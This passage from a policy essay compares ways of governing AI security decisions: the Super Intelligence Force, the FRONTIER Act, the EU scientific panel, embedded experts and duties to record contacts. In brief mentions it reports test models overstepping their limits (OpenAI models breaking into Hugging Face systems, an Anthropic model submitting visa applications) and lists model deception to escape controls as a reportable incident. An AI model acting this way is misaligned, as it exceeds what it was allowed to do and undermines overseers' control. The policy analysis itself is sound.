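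Cruz has a point about disclosure. Sacks's conflict of interest led to a waiver that Warren could criticise in detail. People on loan from universities are also subject to section 208, but it covers their own finances and their employer's, not those of their employer's donors. So no conflict rule required anyone to disclose that the foundation behind Buchanan's centre had a funder with a stake in Anthropic. The Examiner got its documents through the Freedom of Information Act and published them in April 2026, about four years after Matheny left.

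A donor who pays for dozens of specialists may not need to influence any of them, because choosing whom to fund already affects which views are available when the White House seeks expertise. The same concern applies to Horizon's fellowships. The alternative in 2021 was probably fewer people who understood chips, so it would be better to keep the specialists and disclose who funds them.

### What Congress could ask in 2026

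Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked the most precise questions, in their letter of 18 June about the export controls on Anthropic (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked about the legal basis and the test results, when officials first told the company of their concern and "through what channel," whether officials had asked it to pause voluntarily, and how long it had before the formal order. They also asked who in the administration would decide when to restore access, and whether Commerce had sent, or meant to send, such letters to other AI developers. Full answers would settle much of the dispute about whether Anthropic got a fair chance to fix the problem.

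The four members asked for a reply by 26 June, the day Commerce first eased the controls. Their letter has no legal force, because only a committee or a full chamber can compel answers, and in practice that requires the majority party's support. Jeffrey Kessler answered a few of their questions in public testimony to Congress in July, but he did not make clear who had called whom.

By then, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration opposed regulation but intervened case by case without clear rules. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still asking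 to see the testing framework.

Some Republicans also wanted to know more. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. That September, ten House members from both parties, including three who had signed the June letter, asked for legislation on AI oversight. They wrote that Congress couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The House was about to go into recess until after the midterm elections. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation on the day Trump and the executives agreed to their accord. Johnson, the leader of the House, had helped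 start the accord, so he was taking part in the informal process that House members were trying to investigate.

### Subpoenas from January 2027

Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, and hearings and subpoenas on AI are likely to follow. Raskin is in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, Garcia the House Oversight Committee, and Warren the Senate Banking Committee. All three have already written letters that could be the basis for subpoenas.

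Committees will find it easiest to get testimony from departments. Lutnick and Bessent run departments that depend on Congress for money, and officials there routinely testify. White House staff are harder to question. Administrations of both parties have claimed that the president's close advisers can't be forced to testify. Trial judges have rejected the claim, but litigation takes time. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't hear from him until June 2021. If Miller fought a subpoena for that long, Trump's term would be over.

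Punishing a witness who defies a congressional subpoena is also difficult. Biden's Justice Department prosecuted Steve Bannon, who went to prison in 2024 for defying a House subpoena about a period when he was a private citizen in touch with Trump. Trump's Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a witness for protecting Trump's conversations.

The callers may be the best source on what was said. Companies keep their own emails, calendars and briefing notes for their chief executives, and they have reasons to stay on good terms with whichever party controls Congress. Zuckerberg and people close to Amazon have already given the press their versions of events. The White House might claim that executive privilege protects such conversations, but the claim is weaker when the other person was an executive pursuing his company's business. A committee that wants to know what Trump heard on 21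 May could start by asking Sacks for his phone records and any notes he made. No records law required him to keep notes of a private call, but destroying any after a subpoena arrived could be a crime.

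## Ways to organise AI security decisions

Subpoenas may show in a year or two how officials reached a decision about a model. They can't improve the next decision, which depends on how the government organises the work beforehand. Four ways of doing that are in use or under discussion:

- a single coordinator who answers to the president;
- a body that Congress creates and gives powers of its own;
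- technical experts inside the offices that already decide;
- a duty to record decisions and the contacts behind them.

A government could adopt all four approaches at once. They differ in how technical knowledge reaches decision-makers, who is accountable for the result, how fast they work and how easily people can bypass them.

### A coordinator: the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel agency, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists JD Vance and Scott Bessent as members. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays press accounts of the charter, adds Pete Hegseth and two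 outsiders, David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

All four leaders of the White House's AI task force have law degrees, judging by the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton also earned an engineering degree in 1988, and Kupor helped to build a large venture capital firm. The task force therefore has to get its knowledge of AI elsewhere. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability."

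Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks, the council's co-chair, has called outside assessments of AI models "pseudoscience." Two other members, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, signed the September accord, so they will advise the force on how to hold their own companies accountable. The council's open-meeting duties should at least let outsiders see some of the work.

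The force adopted its charter at the same meeting. The charter gives it 120 days to report, which means by 12 February 2027 if the count starts from that meeting. Beyond cyberattacks, the charter covers biological safety, water, finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services. It lets the force consider recommending a law requiring AI companies to report security breaches and jailbreaks to the government. Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies.

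#### What czars can do

Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Clayton can't sign an export letter, cancel a Pentagon contract or order a company to withdraw a model. He can only persuade the people who have those powers, or ask Trump to instruct them.

Presidents have often appointed coordinators like this. *Czars in the White House* (2015), by the political scientists Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, covers cases from the energy czar of the 1970s, through the drug and AIDS czars, to Barack Obama's advisers. They argue that presidents use czars to get round a complicated bureaucracy and a polarised Congress. Trump is in much the same position in October 2026.

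Two of those czars had very different powers. William Simon's office could decide who got fuel during the oil embargo of 1973 and 1974. Kristine Gebbie, Bill Clinton's first AIDS coordinator, had a small staff and no control over the agencies that spent the money, and she resigned after about a year. Clayton is somewhere between them. As director of national intelligence, he has real influence over the intelligence agencies' budgets and priorities, but outside them he depends on Trump's backing, which Sean Cairncross's fall in November suggests can be lost quickly.

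#### Following up the September accord

The force's main business so far has been the accord that six companies signed in September. Its four layers of controls are:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor that assesses them;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

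The accord's text leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). On the day of the signing, Dario Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

On 3 December members of the force met SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet.

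The dates are an improvement, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But Meta presumably picks and pays the auditor, and the findings go to Meta's board. None of the published commitments includes sending results to the government, so the force would still learn about a dangerous model from the company that made it.

Michael is building a system to close part of that gap, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force's leaders also warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. They responded quickly, which is a strength of having a coordinator. But Michael is an odd choice because he wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and a company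 deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure will consider who will read the report.

A coordinator is also easy to bypass. A chief executive who doesn't like what Clayton is planning can call Trump. Congress was partly outside the arrangement from the start, since several influential Republican senators reportedly learned of the force only when Trump announced it.

### A body with its own powers: the FRONTIER Act

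The most detailed American alternative is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and license private "independent verification organisations" to assess developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how a restriction would come about:

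1. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier. The verifier can see its unredacted records at any time.
2. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
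3. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model. An order based on a preliminary determination lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and is renewable only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Congress receives every order.

Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June came with almost none of this. Under the bill, he could still have acted within a day, since the secretary may skip advance notice if the danger is too imminent. But he would have had to state his reasons and explain what Anthropic must do to get the order lifted.

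The expertise comes mostly from outside government. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, counts this as a strength because the industry's specialists have more capacity than Commerce does. The worry is that developers pay the verifiers who judge them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgage bonds before 2008. To address this, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

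The verifiers would also have to make a political judgement. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That could mean weighing a faster search for medicines against a small chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and the bill would leave much of that choice to private firms.

The office that the FRONTIER Act would create looks weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the bill mentions the under secretary only in a one-line definition, with no budget and no special hiring powers. As introduced, the bill would let the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, fill this powerful job alone, whereas the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The new office would start with no staff and have 180 days to write most of the rules. An earlier draft would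 have given the existing testing centre much more money and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. The drafters could still fix these problems in committee.

The emergency order would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary could avoid the hearing by giving a different reason for acting, such as the chance that Chinese military intelligence might use the model. Lutnick's June letter already cited a regulation about such use.

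In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering going further by placing a legal duty on developers to take reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof and sent in government auditors, and companies could have challenged a blocked release in federal court. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any bill this Congress doesn't pass lapses in early January, and Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign one that set new rules.

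### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over the most capable general-purpose models. It also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. The panel can have up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers.

The panel can issue a "qualified alert", which must give reasons, when it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or hire experts (including panel members) to do it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

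This arrangement lets experts start a case without waiting for a politician to consult them. In June, American officials asked the NSA a question, and outside specialists had no formal way to tell them it was the wrong one. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and if it does, demanding documents, evaluating a model and hearing the developer's side would probably take weeks. The European process therefore suits a slow-building danger better than an emergency.

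A private call from one chief executive is unlikely to stop the Commission, which decides collectively, but pressure from another government might. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge the system by.

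### Experts inside existing offices

The government needs no new law to place specialists beside the officials who already make the decisions. The Tech Force, which the personnel agency started in 2025, recruits technologists for fixed terms in federal departments, and Trump's June order directed the agency to expand cybersecurity hiring through the program. His memorandum three days later ordered an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve," which Horizon describes as a vetted pool of outside experts whom the government can call on. Horizon has also launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to get experienced people into federal offices quickly.

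This is the easiest of the four designs to adopt, because the same officials would still decide and answer for the result. It can also be very fast. If someone reports a dangerous flaw in a public model, an adviser with an ordinary account can check older models for the same flaw that afternoon. A reserve would help with classified work, because its members would have had security vetting before the emergency.

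It is hard to find experts with no stake in the answer, because most people who know frontier models well work for the companies that build them or used to. The Army faced this problem in June 2025, when it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including serving executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. If the warning concerned an Anthropic model, conflict-of-interest law could rule out reservists from Anthropic and perhaps those from its rivals, leaving fewer experts just when the government needed them. Kupor's policies also conflict, because his agency recruits the experts but wrote the rule that makes many career officials easier to dismiss.

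Officials also have to consult the experts they have. Most British departments have had chief scientific advisers for years. In July 2020 the Treasury, under Rishi Sunak, announced a scheme to subsidise restaurant meals during the pandemic. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he and his colleagues hadn't known about it beforehand, and that it was very likely to increase infections. Sunak answered that the advisers had weeks to object before it began and didn't. Both accounts may be true, but either way Sunak announced a policy with obvious medical effects without hearing from the government's large scientific staff.

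### Teaching the leaders: China's study sessions

Another approach is to teach leaders about a subject before they need to make a decision. Since 2002 the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party, has held regular "collective study sessions." An invited scholar gives a lecture, the members discuss it, and the party leader closes with a speech. Two sessions have been about AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured in April 2025. At the second, Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

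No American institution requires the president and his cabinet to attend a lecture by a computer scientist. If Elizabeth Saunders is right that leaders need enough experience to question their advisers, even an hour spent learning what a jailbreak is could have helped the officials who met on 12 June.

The Politburo may not learn much from its study sessions, though. Wen-Hsuan Tsai and Nicola Dean, in *The CCP's Learning System* (2013), argue that the party's study system serves to unify officials' thinking as well as to help the regime adapt. State media report the leader's speech at length but barely mention the lecture, and a scholar speaking in front of Xi is unlikely to contradict his policy. The sessions are probably better evidence of the leadership's existing priorities than of how it chose them.

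The US Senate tried something similar in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which executives and others briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a full record, so outsiders could not check what the executives had claimed. They also think the secrecy helped to defeat the AI bills that followed, but that is a separate claim and hard to show, since most bills fail and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the talks.

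### A duty to record decisions and contacts

Two British inquiries examined what happens when leaders decide informally. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence behind the invasion of Iraq in a report published in July 2004. He counted about 25 meetings, between April 2002 and the invasion in March 2003, at which a small group of ministers, officials and military officers did the main work on Iraq policy. The full Cabinet often heard about Iraq, but mostly in spoken briefings, and it never discussed the excellent papers that officials had written.

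Butler thought this made it much harder for ministers outside the small group to use their own judgement. He considered the risk especially serious where hard facts are scarce, as they also are about a new model's abilities. He also found that the government's public dossier on Iraqi weapons had dropped the warnings about how limited some of the intelligence was. Something similar may have happened in June 2026, when a report about a narrow bypass turned into talk of a "cyber weapon."

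A useful rule would stop a decision from taking effect until the people responsible had read a short paper on the evidence, including its weaknesses. A rule that only told officials to write things down would not have helped with Iraq, because the papers existed. For an AI model, the paper might be one page saying who raised the concern, what they tested, whether other models do the same, and who disagrees. The comparison with other models would have been valuable by itself on 12 June. An official could write the page in an hour or two.

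The Covid-19 Inquiry shows how much disappears without such a rule. Ministers and advisers did a good deal of business on WhatsApp. The Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the inquiry Boris Johnson's unredacted messages, and lost in July 2023. About 5,000 messages from the first months of 2020 then turned out to be missing from his old phone. In November 2025, more than five years after the first lockdown, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, published her report on decisions at the centre of government and described a "toxic and chaotic" culture there.

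Governments can record their contacts with outside organisations as well as the reasons for their decisions. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with these organisations every few months. The lists are often vague, but reporters can use them. The lists are also easy to avoid. In 2020 the former prime minister David Cameron texted Sunak on behalf of Greensill Capital, a finance company that employed him and wanted access to a pandemic loan scheme. The texts weren't on the lists and became public only in 2021.

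Butler said there was no single ideal system of collective government, and prime ministers should be free to work in different ways. Delaying the release of records, as the US does with presidential records, can protect frank advice, but the name of a chief executive who called about his own product needs much less protection.

### One warning, four designs

Suppose staff at a cloud company get a rival's new model to write working attacks on hospital software. Their chief executive wants to warn the government, but the model's developer says older models can do the same. The table shows how each design would handle the warning, with the American and European statutes on separate rows.

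| Design | Who is told | Who tests | Who decides | What is published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Intelligence Force | Whichever member the caller knows | The NSA or the Commerce testing centre, if Clayton asks | Trump, with Lutnick signing any export letter | Nothing, unless the White House wants to |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer's verifier and the Commerce Department | The verifier, using the developer's own records | The commerce secretary, subject to a hearing and a court | The order goes to Congress |
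| EU AI Act | The AI Office | The AI Office or experts it hires | The Commission, subject to EU courts | Probably nothing until a decision |
| Experts in existing offices | The official whom the caller rings, and the official's adviser | The adviser, perhaps the same day | The same official as now | Nothing |
| Duty to record | The same official, who logs the call | Whoever the official asks, with question and answer on file | The same official, in writing | The contact within months; the reasons with secrets removed |

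The first step is less straightforward than the table suggests. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents": theft of a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. The list doesn't include a bypass that a cloud company finds before anyone is hurt. A large developer must also report catastrophic risks from its models, but this developer thinks there isn't one. The cloud company's chief executive would probably ring Lutnick, as he would today.

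At the testing stage, the outcome depends on the developer's reply about older models. The adviser can check it fastest, while a verifier could check it more thoroughly but might then have to argue about what the answer means in law. The bill excludes information that people can already find from a source "other than a foundation model," so a rival's model giving the same help doesn't clearly excuse the developer.

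Now suppose that the developer's chief executive phones Trump on Tuesday and asks him to leave the model alone. Under the Super Intelligence Force, that call could settle the matter and leave no record outside the White House. An adviser at Treasury or Commerce could do nothing about it either. A duty to record contacts would produce a record of the call if staff put it through, but perhaps not if Trump answered his own phone. The Commission could carry on, though it might have to consider the risk of tariffs.

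Under the FRONTIER Act, Trump could press Lutnick not to issue an order. The verifier's referral would still exist, because the 72-hour deadline doesn't depend on what the president wants. But Congress would receive only the orders Lutnick issues and a twice-yearly report on how he has used the power. The official summary mentions no requirement that he tell Congress about a referral he has turned down. An extra sentence in the bill could require him to do so within about a week and give his reasons.
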